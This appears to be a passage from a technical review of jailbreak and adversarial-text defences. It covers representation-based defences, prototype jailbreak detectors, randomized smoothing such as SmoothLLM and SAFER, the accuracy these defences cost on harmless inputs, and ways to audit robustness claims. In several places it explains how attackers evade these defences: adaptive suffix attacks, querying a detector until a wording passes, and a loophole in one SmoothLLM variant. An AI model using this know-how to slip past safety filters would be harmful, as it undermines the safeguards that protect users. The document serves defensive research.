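Simko and colleagues also tested the method with parts of the loss removed. The embedding attack succeeded on nine of the 41 requests when the loss neither clustered harmful representations nor separated them from harmless ones. Adding the clustering reduced this to three. Adding the separation as well raised it to five, but eliminated GCG's one remaining success. These counts support the clustering more than the separation, which the paper presents as an important part of the method.

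The strongest evidence for the separation comes from measuring distances. The researchers translated harmful examples into five languages or randomly changed their capitalisation, then compared how far each defence moved the representations of the altered versions and of the originals. A ratio of 1 means that both moved equally far. In the worst case for each example, the ratio averaged 0.63 for circuit breakers, 0.70 for RepBend, 0.78 with clustering only and 0.80 for the full loss. This suggests that the defence carries over to other forms of a request, although a representation can move a long way and still lead to a harmful reply.

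#### Mistral and general ability

Embedding attacks succeeded much more often on Mistral 7B than on Llama against both circuit breakers and the triplet defence, and the triplet defence was only slightly better. Simko and colleagues had kept the settings they chose for Llama, including the margins of 500 for harmless text and 1,500 for harmful text. Distances between representations can differ in scale from model to model, so these settings will probably need retuning for other models.

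On Llama, the triplet defence had little effect on the standard tests of ability.

| Defence | GSM8K (maths problems) | MMLU (general knowledge) | TruthfulQA (written answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.36 | 63.72 | 46.39 |
| Circuit breakers | 75.44 | 63.57 | 48.23 |
| RepBend | 49.05 | 60.26 | 2.08 |
| Triplet | 74.30 | 63.85 | 45.65 |
| Triplet with hard negatives | 74.91 | 63.38 | 44.55 |

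RepBend lost about a third of its GSM8K score and nearly all of its score for written answers on TruthfulQA, so a low attack success rate can partly reflect a model that has become bad at answering questions in general. The triplet defence doesn't have this problem, but these tests contain few questions that sound dangerous. Simko and colleagues acknowledge that their model may produce incoherent text when it mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, and these scores don't measure how often that happens.

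### Detecting jailbreaks by distance

A separate detector can use the same idea without changing the chat model. Its mistakes are also easier to count, because it labels each prompt. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) train a sentence encoder to give similar vectors to texts with the same label, harmful or harmless, and different vectors to texts with different labels. They then group each class into clusters and use the cluster centres as prototypes. Their detector, JDPI, labels a new prompt by comparing its distances to the nearest harmful prototype and the nearest harmless one.

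The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful ones that it lets through.

| Test data | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (prompts) | 5.02% | 6.63% |
| WildJailbreak (prompts) | 4.85% | 4.68% |
| BeaverTails (questions with answers) | 15.10% | 23.08% |
| TomGibbs (coded requests, as single prompts) | 10.98% | 9.86% |

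About half or more of the inputs in each test are harmful, a much higher share than most services would see. If one prompt in 100 were harmful, a detector with the error rates measured on WildGuardMix would flag about 93 harmful prompts and 497 harmless ones in every 10,000, so more than four fifths of its warnings would be false.

Conversations are harder to classify. Qiu and Li flagged a TomGibbs conversation if any turn looked harmful. The false-positive rate was 51.22% when the detector judged each turn separately and 21.95% when it also saw the user's earlier messages. With those messages, it flagged none of the entirely ordinary conversations but 45% of those that used harmful-sounding words for a harmless purpose. The false-positive rate also depends heavily on when training stops. With earlier messages included, it ranged from 18.29% to 100% across six saved versions of the encoder.

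The prototypes themselves add little. An ordinary classifier on the same encoder was slightly more accurate on WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, and clearly more accurate on the other two datasets when it judged complete prompts. However, JDPI needs fewer labelled examples, and it flagged fewer harmless conversations in the multi-turn test.

Both approaches depend on training data that resembles the inputs the detector will receive. When trained on WildJailbreak, JDPI scored 95.24% on that dataset, while Llama Guard 3, a general-purpose safety model not trained on it, scored 71.24%. When trained on BeaverTails or TomGibbs instead, JDPI scored 63.65% and 61.33% on WildJailbreak, below Llama Guard 3. Across all 12 combinations in which the training and test datasets differed, JDPI flagged an average of 32.63% of harmless inputs and missed an average of 26.05% of harmful ones.

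All of these results come from fixed datasets. The jailbreaks in them were aimed at chat models, and nobody had adjusted their wording to get past JDPI. An attacker who could query the detector would try different wordings until one landed nearer to a harmless prototype, much as TextFooler does with a review. The miss rates in the table don't measure how often that would work.

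## Measuring the cost in clean accuracy

Most texts that reach a deployed defence come from honest users, so the builder also needs to know how the defence affects accuracy on those texts. Random edits that hide an attacker's changes also hide some of the evidence the classifier needs.

Suppose two unaltered ten-word reviews differ in only one word, which is "funny" in one and "dull" in the other. The program keeps one random word in each copy and masks the other nine. The differing word is visible in only a tenth of the copies, and the rest look the same for both reviews, so their shares of "positive" votes can differ by at most ten percentage points. This limit protects a review when an attacker changes one word, but it also applies when the difference is genuine. The smoothed classifier can still get both reviews right, for example with 55% and 45% "positive" votes, but only if the base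 classifier is almost evenly split on the copies that hide the word.

Longer inputs tolerate more noise because they tend to repeat their evidence. Cohen and colleagues found the same with images, where noise that makes a 56 × 56 pixel photograph too noisy to recognise leaves a 224 × 224 version recognisable.

Smoothing can make a model answer wrongly or abstain, and it requires many extra runs of the model. Builders can often reduce one of these problems by making another worse, so it's important to measure all three at the same settings.

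### Choosing a noise level

Ye and colleagues measured how SAFER's accuracy on IMDB changes with the maximum size of a word's perturbation set, the list from which SAFER draws random replacements. The base classifier was a convolutional network.

| Maximum set size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 22.89 |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 11.16 |
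| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 6.93 |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 4.85 |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 2.41 |

To choose a limit from this table, we can first cross out every row that another row beats on both measures. A limit of 50 beats 20, and 100 beats both 250 and 1,000, which leaves 50 and 100.

Which setting is better depends on how often attacks happen. In the worst case, the attacker succeeds on every review without a certificate. If a share a of all reviews are attacks, accuracy is then the clean accuracy minus a times the gap between clean and certified accuracy. The two settings are equally good when a is about 9%, and a limit of 100 is better when attacks are more common. However, the difference in clean accuracy is only 0.39 points, which could be due to chance in training, while the difference in certified accuracy is 3.84 points. A limit of 100, Ye and colleagues' default, therefore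 seems sensible even if attacks are fairly rare.

More noise eventually lowers both clean and certified accuracy, because certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. Raising the limit from 100 to 250 narrows the gap between them by 2.1 points, but clean accuracy falls by 3.3 points, so certified accuracy falls by 1.2. At a limit of 1,000, about 96% of the correct answers are certified, but the classifier mislabels almost a third of the reviews.

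The table has no row for the network without smoothing, so it doesn't show the full loss in clean accuracy. However, ordinary BERT classified 91% of the reviews correctly, and SAFER's certified accuracy with BERT was 87.35%. SAFER's clean accuracy must be at least as high as its certified accuracy, so smoothing lowered BERT's clean accuracy by at most about 3.7 points.

#### Images and masked news stories

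Clean accuracy fell more for ImageNet photographs, which have 1,000 possible labels. The last column follows from the largest radius that 100,000 unanimous votes can certify.

| Noise, σ | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 37% at radius 1 | 1.91 |
| 1 | 44% | 12% at radius 3 | 3.81 |

A builder who needs a radius of 1 can't use σ = 0.25, however well the network performs, and moving to σ = 0.5 lowers clean accuracy (also called standard accuracy) by ten points. Cohen and colleagues' table lists σ = 0.5 as the best setting for a radius of 2, with 19% certified accuracy. That can't be right, because the largest possible radius at that setting is 1.91. The 19% probably belongs to σ = 1, in which case a radius of 2 means accepting a clean accuracy of 44%, not 57%.

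Masking reduces accuracy surprisingly little on AG News. *MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) reprints the RanMASK results, in which accuracy was 96.2% with 40% of the words masked, 95.7% with 60% and 91.1% with 90%. Masking 90% leaves only about four words visible in each copy of an average story. The labels are broad topics such as sport and business, and several words in a story usually indicate the same topic.

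Increasing the share of masked words from 40% to 60% is worth the loss of half a point of clean accuracy, because the worst-case masking bound can't certify anything until more than half the words are masked.

### Comparing accuracy and running time

*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares its own defence, AdvFooler, with others, including FreeLB and ASCC, on the same BERT model. FreeLB trains the model adversarially on shifted embeddings. ASCC also trains on altered embeddings, but it creates them by blending the embeddings of a word's possible substitutes, so it covers larger changes.

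| Defence | Clean accuracy, AG News | Clean accuracy, IMDB | Time for the IMDB test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.14% | 92.14% | 75 seconds |
| SAFER | 94.42% | 92.12% | 1,772 seconds |
| RanMASK | 90.14% | 92.61% | 1,752 seconds |
| AdvFooler | 93.67% | 91.90% | 77 seconds |
| FreeLB | 95.07% | 92.33% | 75 seconds |
| InfoBERT | 95.01% | 91.71% | 75 seconds |
| ASCC | 90.07% | 88.48% | 90 seconds |

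On AG News, RanMASK lowered clean accuracy by five points and SAFER by less than one. Replacing a word with a synonym preserves more of the evidence than masking it, but protects against fewer attacks. On the much longer IMDB reviews, neither method measurably reduced accuracy, although the masking rate may have differed between the two datasets.

Both smoothing methods took about 23 times as long as ordinary BERT because they answer by taking a vote over many copies of the input. The certificates for text described earlier used 4,000 or 5,000 copies each, so they would take far longer.

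AdvFooler avoids most of this loss of clean accuracy by adding Gaussian noise to the vectors inside the network and running it only once. The noise makes the model's scores unreliable, so TextFooler has trouble finding the most influential words. On IMDB, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 11.9% to 49.1%. But AdvFooler has no certificate, and an attacker could repeat each query and average out the noise, which Hoang and colleagues acknowledge they didn't test.

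The noise level was chosen so that clean accuracy on the test set fell by at most one point. A builder should use separate validation data for this choice, or the reported loss of accuracy may be too low. As with SAFER, stronger noise helped only up to a point. Once clean accuracy started to fall, accuracy under attack fell too.

#### When an abstention is cheap

Without computing a certificate, Cohen and colleagues' image classifier needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds per photograph. With σ = 0.25, it got 65% of ImageNet photographs right, two points below the 67% in the table.

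Accuracy fell so little because the classifier abstained mostly on photographs it would have misclassified. But abstaining isn't always harmless. A spam filter has to either deliver or withhold each message, and if it delivers every message it abstains on, an attacker can get spam through just by making the vote close.

### The cost for a chat model

Smoothing a chat model often reduces clean accuracy more, because a request can depend on a few exact words and most chat models have had no training on damaged text. Robey and colleagues measured this loss for SmoothLLM with multiple-choice tests. In PIQA, the model chooses which of two methods would achieve an everyday physical goal. OpenBookQA contains science questions with four options, and in ToxiGen the model judges whether a statement is toxic. The figures below are for Llama 2 with 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed.

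| Test | Random guessing | No defence | One run of characters replaced | Scattered characters replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50% | 76.7% | 70.3% | 64.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 33.8% | 25.6% | 24.8% |
| ToxiGen | 50% | 51.6% | 49.3% | 46.5% |

The drop that the paper mentions in its main text is on PIQA, where accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. This is larger than it looks, because the undefended model scored only 26.7 points above guessing and lost 6.4 of them. On OpenBookQA, SmoothLLM removed almost all of the model's advantage over guessing, though Robey and colleagues describe the results with and without the defence as particularly close on both OpenBookQA and ToxiGen. The undefended model was barely better than guessing on ToxiGen, so that test can't show how much damage the defence does.

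The 70.3% accuracy also depends on using 20 copies. It was 67.0% with 10 copies and 58.0% with 2, so extra queries can recover some of the lost accuracy.

Replacing a single run of characters damages harmless questions less than replacing scattered characters, because the rest of the prompt stays intact, but it also disrupts attacks less. With two copies of the prompt and 10% of the characters changed, the suffix attack on Vicuna succeeded 39.8% of the time when the changes formed a single run and 13.9% when they were scattered, compared with 98% without a defence.

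These figures make it important to compare protection and loss of clean accuracy at the same settings. Robey and colleagues tried many combinations of perturbation rate and number of copies, and their main chart of attack success shows the best result for each model. A builder who takes the lowest attack success rate from that chart and the smallest loss of accuracy from the PIQA results may be combining figures from two different versions of the defence.

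Too much noise can also make SmoothLLM appear less safe. With four or fewer copies, changing 20% of the characters sometimes led to a higher attack success rate than changing fewer. The model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and the judge counted this as a jailbreak because the reply contained none of the usual refusal phrases.

#### Instructions and open-ended requests

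Ji and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on more demanding tasks, using ten copies of each prompt with 10% of the characters changed in each copy. InstructionFollow measures how often replies obey exact requirements, such as using only lower-case letters. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 prefers the model's reply to one from an older model. The last two rows show SemanticSmooth, which rewords the prompt in one of seven ways.

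| Defence | Vicuna, InstructionFollow | Vicuna, AlpacaEval | Llama 2, InstructionFollow | Llama 2, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 86.9% | 44.7% | 90.4% |
| SmoothLLM, scattered characters | 18.7% | 58.7% | 14.3% | 67.9% |
| SmoothLLM, one run of characters | 29.2% | 70.1% | 25.8% | 75.2% |
| SemanticSmooth, random choice of rewording | 30.7% | 68.2% | 21.9% | 62.3% |
| SemanticSmooth, trained choice of rewording | 44.2% | 84.4% | 31.1% | 81.9% |

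SmoothLLM with scattered changes reduced the share of correctly followed instructions by more than half. The share fell less for GPT-3.5-turbo, from 60.8% to 38.3%.

Rewording at random reduced performance on harmless prompts at least as much overall as replacing a run of characters. The improvement in the last row came from a small trained network that chooses how to reword each prompt. For harmless prompts, it usually chose light edits such as correcting the spelling or changing the tense, while for jailbreaks it tended to choose summarising or reformatting. In effect, the network has to recognise a jailbreak before the defence applies its strongest edits, so an attacker might be able to make it choose a light one instead. The network was trained on other prompts from InstructionFollow, so AlpacaEval is the better test of how it handles new requests. On AlpacaEval, the defence lowered Vicuna's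 score by 2.5 points but Llama 2's by 8.5.

These tests used models from 2023. Newer models may be more accurate on damaged text, so a builder should repeat the measurements on the model they plan to deploy.

#### Refusing harmless requests

A defence that screens prompts can refuse harmless ones. Ji and colleagues tested erase-and-check, which removes tokens from the end of a prompt and uses the model to classify each shortened version. It refuses the request if the model classifies any of up to 20 versions as harmful. With Llama 2 as the classifier, it refused 25.2% of the prompts in InstructionFollow and 27.3% of those in AlpacaEval. With GPT-3.5-turbo, it refused 3.1% and 4.0%.

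Checking 20 versions gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, but a single check by Llama 2 already flagged 20.7% and 25.1% of the same prompts, so the extra checks weren't the main cause. Replacing the judge would help honest users more than reducing the number of checks. Qiu and Li's 2026 results on unfamiliar datasets show that more recent detectors can have the same problem.

#### Running time and the attacker's costs

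A user's wait depends on how many copies of the prompt the hardware can process at once. In Robey and colleagues' tests on Vicuna with inserted characters, two copies took 3.54 seconds and ten took 4.16. The wait grew by only 18% because the copies ran largely in parallel, but the model still had to process five times as many prompts. With the 2026 disrupt-and-repair defence, which also rewrites each copy, going from one copy to ten made the wait eleven times as long.

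Robey and colleagues argue that most of the computational burden falls on the attacker, who needs about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix, while SmoothLLM needs at most about 20 to defend against it. But the defender has to copy every prompt, including harmless ones, and making ten copies adds nine queries per prompt. If fewer than one prompt in about 28,000 contains a new suffix, the defender runs more extra queries than the attacker needs to produce the suffixes. An attacker who reuses a suffix needs even fewer.

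### Answering the original prompt

Robey and colleagues describe a variant of SmoothLLM that aims to preserve the quality of replies to honest users by using the altered copies only for the vote. It treats a prompt as an attack only if the replies to all the copies are jailbreaks. Otherwise, it returns the model's reply to the original prompt. They report that this variant followed instructions as well as the undefended model at every perturbation level they tried.

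The rule has a serious flaw as they describe it. If a suffix works on the original prompt but the random edits make it fail in all ten copies, the vote is that there is no jailbreak. The program then sends the original prompt to the model with its suffix intact and returns the harmful reply. If the suffix still works in every copy, the program returns one of the harmful replies to the copies. Either way, an attack that works on the undefended model should still work.

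The published results don't fit that rule. On Vicuna, the variant reduced the suffix attack's success rate from 58% to 0%, and reduced the success rate of PAIR, which rewords requests in fluent prose, from 82% to 43%. The experiments may have used a different rule, or the description may have the two cases reversed.

A safer rule is to answer the original prompt only if the model also answers the altered copies, and to refuse otherwise. The disrupt-and-repair defence applies this rule by majority vote, so an attack must still work after the random edits in most of the copies for the user to see the model's reply to the original.

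Requiring the model to answer every copy would be stricter than a majority vote, but it would block more honest users. If the model wrongly refuses 2% of damaged copies, independently of each other, then about 18% of harmless prompts will have at least one refusal among ten copies. Under the same assumption, a majority vote would almost never refuse a harmless prompt. In practice the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because some harmless requests sound dangerous however the program alters them.

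### Training on noisy text

The usual remedy for lost accuracy is to train the base classifier on the same kind of noise that will be added to its inputs in use, as Cohen and colleagues did. Because each pixel of an image adds a dimension, a noisy copy is almost never close to the original, so a network trained on clean images has been trained on almost nothing like it.

Ye and colleagues apply fresh random substitutions to every batch of training texts, and with BERT they adjust only the top layer. They report that training with these substitutions improves the smoothed classifier, but their main results don't include a version trained without them, so we can't tell how much they help. Hoang and colleagues give some indirect evidence. They found that masking words or replacing them with synonyms changed BERT's loss much more than AdvFooler's internal noise did, and that accuracy dropped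 significantly without suitable training and a vote.

RanMASK's 91.1% accuracy with 90% of words masked is also encouraging, since its classifier was trained on masked news stories. But the method needs a separate classifier for each dataset and masking rate.

### Restoring the text before classifying it

Denoising repairs the altered copies and leaves the classifier unchanged. MaskPure masks 30% of the words in each of 11 copies of a text. A second BERT model fills in the missing words, an ordinary classifier labels each completed copy, and a vote among the labels decides the result. This requires at least 22 model runs per text.

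MaskPure had very little effect on clean accuracy. On AG News, ordinary BERT scored 95.9% and MaskPure scored between 95.6% and 96.3%, depending on how it combined the votes and which attack the test used. On IMDB, MaskPure scored 91% to 94%, compared with 92.7% for BERT, but the test had only 100 reviews, so a difference of a point or two means little.

An earlier method, Text Purification, used one model both to fill in the masks and to classify the text. Its clean accuracy on AG News was 90.6%. Gietz and Kalita suggest that the two tasks compete when one model learns both. They train the filling model separately, on texts from the same dataset, so that its output resembles the classifier's training texts. Training the models separately may explain the five-point difference between the methods, although Text Purification also used adversarial training, which could have lowered its accuracy.

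Filling in masked words doesn't recover the information they carried. If the only word that shows whether a reviewer liked a film is masked, the filling model has to predict it from the rest of the sentence, and a fluent but wrong prediction may mislead the classifier more than a blank would. The results at higher masking rates suggest that this affects clean accuracy.

| Share of words masked | RanMASK, trained on masked text | MaskPure, words restored |
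|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| 50% | 95.7% | 95.4% |
| 60% | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| 70% | 94.5% | 93.1% |

RanMASK used RoBERTa here and MaskPure used BERT, so part of the difference may come from the models. Still, the table doesn't suggest that restoring words is more accurate than training on masked text. Restoring words does allow one classifier to be used at every masking rate. It also keeps a valid masking certificate valid, provided the filling model always makes the same guesses for the same masked text, because texts that are identical once masked then stay identical after restoration.

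### Why adversarial training often costs nothing

In Hoang and colleagues' comparison, FreeLB and InfoBERT stayed within half a point of ordinary BERT's clean accuracy on both datasets. SCAL raised BERT's average on the GLUE language tasks, and the triplet defence for Llama 3 left its general-ability scores almost unchanged. All of these methods use the complete text at inference, so they don't lose information to noise.

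Small shifts during training can also improve accuracy directly. If L(x) is the loss on a text, g is its gradient and ε is the length of the shift, then for small ε

L(x + εg/‖g‖) ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖

Training on the shifted text therefore adds a penalty that grows with the length of the gradient. If the clean loss is 0.20, the gradient has length 0.4 and ε is 0.5, the shifted loss is about 0.40, and half of that is the penalty. The model can reduce the penalty by making its output change more gradually around the training texts. The penalty is a form of regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting accidental details of its training data and often improves its performance on new texts.

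The penalty only discourages the model from reacting sharply to small shifts, so it can still rely on clues that an attacker could change. FreeLB's clean accuracy on IMDB was slightly above that of ordinary BERT, but TextFooler reduced its accuracy to 28.9%.

Training on larger changes can lower clean accuracy by several points. ASCC, which covers blends of all of a word's listed substitutes, lost 5.1 points on AG News and 3.7 on IMDB. The loss didn't bring extra protection in these tests, since TextFooler left ASCC with 41.2% accuracy on AG News and FreeLB with 49.9%. Training on actual word changes doesn't always cause a large loss. Meng and colleagues trained on fresh word-level attacks and kept clean accuracy within about a point of ordinary training.

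The same method can also lower clean accuracy on one dataset and raise it on another. In an earlier study whose figures Gietz and Kalita reprint, FreeLB scored 90.5% on clean AG News stories, compared with 95.9% for BERT, but 96.0% on clean IMDB reviews, compared with 92.7% for BERT. Anyone who wants to know whether adversarial training will reduce their own model's clean accuracy therefore needs to train the model both with and without it, and tune both versions equally carefully.

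### When accuracy and robustness conflict

Cohen and colleagues note that the trade-off they found with noise also appears in adversarially trained image networks, where higher robust accuracy tends to come with lower standard accuracy. Whether the trade-off is unavoidable depends on what evidence the classifier uses and which changes the attacker can make.

To see how the conflict can arise, suppose each review has a star rating that the attacker can't change and that matches the correct label 90% of the time. The review also contains 101 words, each of which independently points to the correct label 60% of the time. A classifier that goes by the majority of the words will be right about 98% of the time. But if the attacker can reverse 25 of those words, this classifier will fail on almost every review.

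A classifier that uses only the star rating scores 90% with or without the attack. Using the words as well can't improve accuracy under attack much, because the attacker can make the words of a positive review look like those of a typical negative one. Robustness therefore lowers clean accuracy by about eight points, and more training data won't change this.

The example assumes that much of the useful evidence is in weak clues, that the attacker can reverse enough of them, and that reversing them does not change the correct label. The last assumption often fails under threat models where the attacker can change any word, such as "love" to "hate".

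Accuracy and robustness are compatible in principle if no text can be reached by permitted changes from both a positive and a negative review. A rule that gives every altered text the label of its original review would then be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. This doesn't show that a network can learn the rule from a realistic amount of data.

Smoothing can reduce accuracy even when the classes are separate. The complete "funny" and "dull" reviews are easy to tell apart, and synonym swaps wouldn't make them the same, but most of their masked copies are identical. In such a case, the loss comes from the choice of random edit, and drawing replacements from a synonym table instead of masking words might avoid it.

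Contrastive adversarial training often doesn't reduce clean accuracy, which is consistent with both arguments. The training doesn't guarantee worst-case performance, so the model can keep using the weak clues that make it accurate and remain vulnerable to an attacker who changes them.

Developers can get some idea of which argument applies by asking people to label texts after permitted changes. If people still choose the original label, it is possible to read those texts both accurately and robustly, and better training might teach a model to do the same. Jin and colleagues' human judges usually chose the original label for short film reviews altered by TextFooler, which suggests that most of the conflict between accuracy and robustness for synonym swaps comes from current models and defences.

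## Checking a claim of robustness

A claim that a model is robust rests on either a certificate or an attack test. Certificates usually go wrong because their assumptions don't hold or because the vendor runs a different system from the one it certified. When an attack test is wrong, the attack was usually too weak to find the model's failures.

### Five checks on a certificate

It saves time to do these in order, since a certificate for the wrong threat model isn't worth checking any further.

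#### Does the threat model cover the likely attacks?

A claim of robustness fails if an attacker can easily make a change that the certificate doesn't cover. Ye and colleagues present SAFER as a guarantee against "any possible synonymous word substitution", and its certified accuracy on IMDB with BERT was 87.35%. In *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023) ran TextFooler and two other word-swapping attacks on BERT with SAFER, which classified between 23.8% and 38.2% of the attacked reviews correctly. These results don't contradict the certificate, because the attacks chose their own replacement words, as a real attacker would, and weren't limited to the ones it covers.

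A certificate can also measure changes using a distance that doesn't suit the attack. *Position* gives a formula for converting a radius from one distance to another, and the result can be very small. If an attacker equally changes all 150,528 colour values in a standard ImageNet photograph, a straight-line radius of 1 covers changes of up to about 0.0026 each, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. For text, the equivalent mistake is to rely on a certificate that counts swapped words when the attacker can insert words.

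A radius larger than a human judge's is another warning sign. Chen and colleagues estimated a human judge's average radius at 2.12 tokens on their harmful requests. The average was 2.76 tokens for a version of their system in which GPT-4o filled in the masked words before the detector read the prompt. If the human estimate is right, that version would still flag some requests after they had become harmless.

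#### Does the guarantee depend on how attacks behave?

A claim fails this check if the vendor presents a guarantee as unconditional when its proof assumes something about the attack. SmoothLLM's proof, for example, assumes that an adversarial suffix stops working once k of its characters have changed.

Moon and colleagues add Gaussian noise inside the network and prove robustness within a radius around the input's embeddings, but they acknowledge that an attacked text may fall outside that radius. Their evidence of robustness to word swaps therefore comes entirely from attack tests, although they describe the method as certifiably robust.

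#### Are the probabilities bounded or only estimated?

Huang and colleagues describe computing upper and lower confidence bounds from the sampled votes as standard practice. A certificate is therefore suspect if it omits the error rate or the number of copies, or if its radius is calculated directly from the vote share. Moon and colleagues' classifier can answer after only five runs. Even if all five agree, the lower bound on the leading label's probability is 0.25 at an error rate of 0.001, which is too low to certify anything.

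The bound also has to be on the right quantity, unlike RanMASK's β, which is an average where the proof needs a worst case.

#### Is the certified system the one in use?

Any difference between the two systems is a sign of failure, including a difference in the number of copies, the model that repairs altered text, or the judge.

Chen and colleagues show that the radius can depend heavily on the repair model. With a diffusion language model, which learns to reconstruct text from damaged versions, the average radius for masked requests was 1.82 tokens. With Vicuna or Llama 3, it was zero, because neither model followed the repair instructions. A vendor that switched to a cheaper repair model could therefore lose the certificate without changing the detector.

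They used a million copies for each certificate, and argue that only the developer has to do this much computation because users need just a small, fixed number of runs. Users do need less computation, but the guarantee may not hold with so few runs because the threshold for flagging a prompt is so low.

Tests of other people's defences can have the same problem. Moon and colleagues report that SAFER took no longer to run than an undefended model, although a vote over many copies should take many times longer. They may have tested SAFER's base classifier without the vote that its certificate requires, which could partly explain its low accuracy under attack.

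For a chat model, the certified system includes the judge, so a new version of the judge needs a new certificate. Suppose a certificate guarantees that the judge will label at least 90% of replies safe. If the judge misses half of all harmful replies and never flags a harmless one, up to 20% of the replies could be harmful. The miss rate may be much higher for replies that an attacker has shaped. If the attacker finds a kind of harmful reply that the judge always misses, the certificate does not limit how many of those replies the model gives.

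#### Does anyone treat the certificate as proof that an answer is right?

A certificate guarantees that similar inputs get the same answer, but that answer may be wrong. *Position* gives the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every input, always with 75% of the vote, so every input gets a certificate even though the classifier is useless.

Users of a deployed system don't know the correct label, so they can't tell from a certificate whether someone has already attacked the text. If an attacker changes six words of a review whose certified radius is two, the altered review can get its own certificate for the wrong label. Displaying "certified" in a product as a sign that an input is safe is a misuse of the certificate, and so is dropping other safeguards because of it.

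*Position* also recommends showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. An attacker can learn from a certificate which changes can't work, which narrows the search for one that does. *Position* accepts that a partial guarantee improves security, and objects mainly to presenting it as complete protection.

### Checking an invented claim

Suppose a company advertises a chat assistant as "certified to block 99% of jailbreaks". Its technical note describes a majority vote over ten altered copies of each prompt, as in SmoothLLM. To test this defence, the company took 200 suffix attacks, made 50 copies of each with scattered characters replaced, and had GPT-4o judge the 10,000 replies. GPT-4o judged 8,000 of them harmless. If each copy has an 80% chance of blocking an attack, a vote of ten succeeds 99.4% of the time.

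1. The threat model is too narrow for the advertisement. All 200 attacks append a suffix, but a user can also reword a request, so the company can claim at most to block suffix attacks.
2. The guarantee is conditional, because the calculation assumes that future suffixes will be as fragile as the 200 in the test.
3. The 80% is an average over different attacks. A confidence bound would lower it only to about 79%, so the sampling looks fine. But the company's records show that 30 of the suffixes gave harmless replies in only a quarter of their copies, while the other 170 did so in about 90%. A vote of ten stops nearly all of the 170 but only about 8% of the 30, so it blocks about 86% overall.
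4. The product differs from the tested system. It replaces a single run of characters, because this does less damage to honest users' prompts. Kumarappan and Mehrotra fitted curves for both kinds of edit. By those curves, reducing an attack's success rate to 5% takes 6 changed characters if they are scattered and 28 if they form a single run. The product also uses a search for refusal phrases as its judge instead of GPT-4o. The 86% figure may not hold after either change.
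5. The product labels each reply "certified safe", but the company has calculated only how often the vote would stop certain attacks. It has no certificate for any individual reply.

The company could honestly say that a laboratory version of its defence should block about 86% of 200 known suffix attacks, which may be useful to a buyer but isn't a certificate.

### Checks on an attack test

#### Did the attacker know about the defence?

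If the researchers prepared their attacks on an undefended model, or used a fixed test set such as ANLI, the results don't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who knows about it. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters by running the same suffix attack with and without knowledge of the defence. They used 50 harmful requests, 20-token suffixes and three open chat models. Four of the defences were deterministic, meaning they made no random edits. One was a perplexity filter and the other three added text to the prompt.

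The table gives the range, across defences and models, of the share of requests on which the attack failed.

| Defence | Attacker knew only the base model | Attacker knew the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Four deterministic defences | 70% to 100% | 0% to 2% |
| Random masking or replacement of tokens | 86% to 100% | 80% to 88% |
| SmoothLLM | not reported | 62% to 68% |

The deterministic defences looked strong until the attacker took them into account. Chen and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have reduced most published defences for image classifiers to 0% robustness over the past decade. They don't dismiss the four defences, because many real attackers know little about the system they attack. The first column is a fair estimate of how the defences perform against those attackers, as long as the details of the defence stay secret.

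#### Did randomness only obstruct the search?

The random defences seem to have done much better, at 62% to 88%, but Chen and colleagues call these figures "extremely loose" upper bounds on worst-case robustness.

An attack program typically makes a small change to the text, checks whether the model's score has moved in the right direction, and keeps the change if it has. If the defence randomly edits the text before each run of the model, those edits also move the score. Suppose a useful change moves the score by 1 point while the random edits move it by up to 10 in either direction. The program will keep many useless changes and discard many useful ones, and may never find an attack that works. But a successful attack can still exist, and someone may find it another way.

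Chen and colleagues argue that the true robustness of a detector that reads randomly masked prompts could be 0% against 20-token suffixes, because adding "do not answer this question" can change its verdict. This suffix wouldn't help anyone get harmful instructions, since it tells the chat model not to give them, but it shows that the search can miss a short, obvious change that fools the detector.

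The figures for random defences can't be used to rank them either. Masking scored higher than SmoothLLM, but Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to masking being more random.

Moon and colleagues found direct evidence of the same effect in text classifiers. They attacked a model that masks random words in several copies of a text and averages its scores over the copies, and they varied the number of copies.

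| Words masked in each copy | Attack success, 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.65% | 97.95% | 99.68% | 100% |
| 4 | 65.34% | 78.86% | 79.74% | 82.64% |

Averaging over more copies makes the scores steadier, which helps the attacker tell which changes are working. If masking had removed the model's weaknesses, steadier scores wouldn't have helped the attacker this much. Moon and colleagues conclude that random masking is robust largely because it obstructs the attack. With four words masked, about 17% of attacks still failed when scores were averaged over 50 copies, so some of the protection may be real.

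Their own defence, RSMI, combines noise inside the network with masking of the words that most influence its loss. On IMDB, it raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 5.9% to 56.4%. But RSMI also benefits from randomness. In one test, accuracy rose from 64% to 74.1% when it drew a second, larger set of randomly masked copies after a close first vote. They attribute this to the attack finding it harder to identify the best direction, so part of the gain may also come from obstructing the attack.

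Voting hides the scores from the attack completely. To avoid this, Moon and colleagues averaged scores in their main tests. They found that switching to votes raised accuracy under TextFooler by between 8.5 and 22.4 points. A large gap between voted and averaged accuracy, or an attack success rate that rises with the number of copies, suggests that the defence mainly hides its weaknesses from the attack. Readers cannot tell whether this is the case from a report that gives only the voted result.

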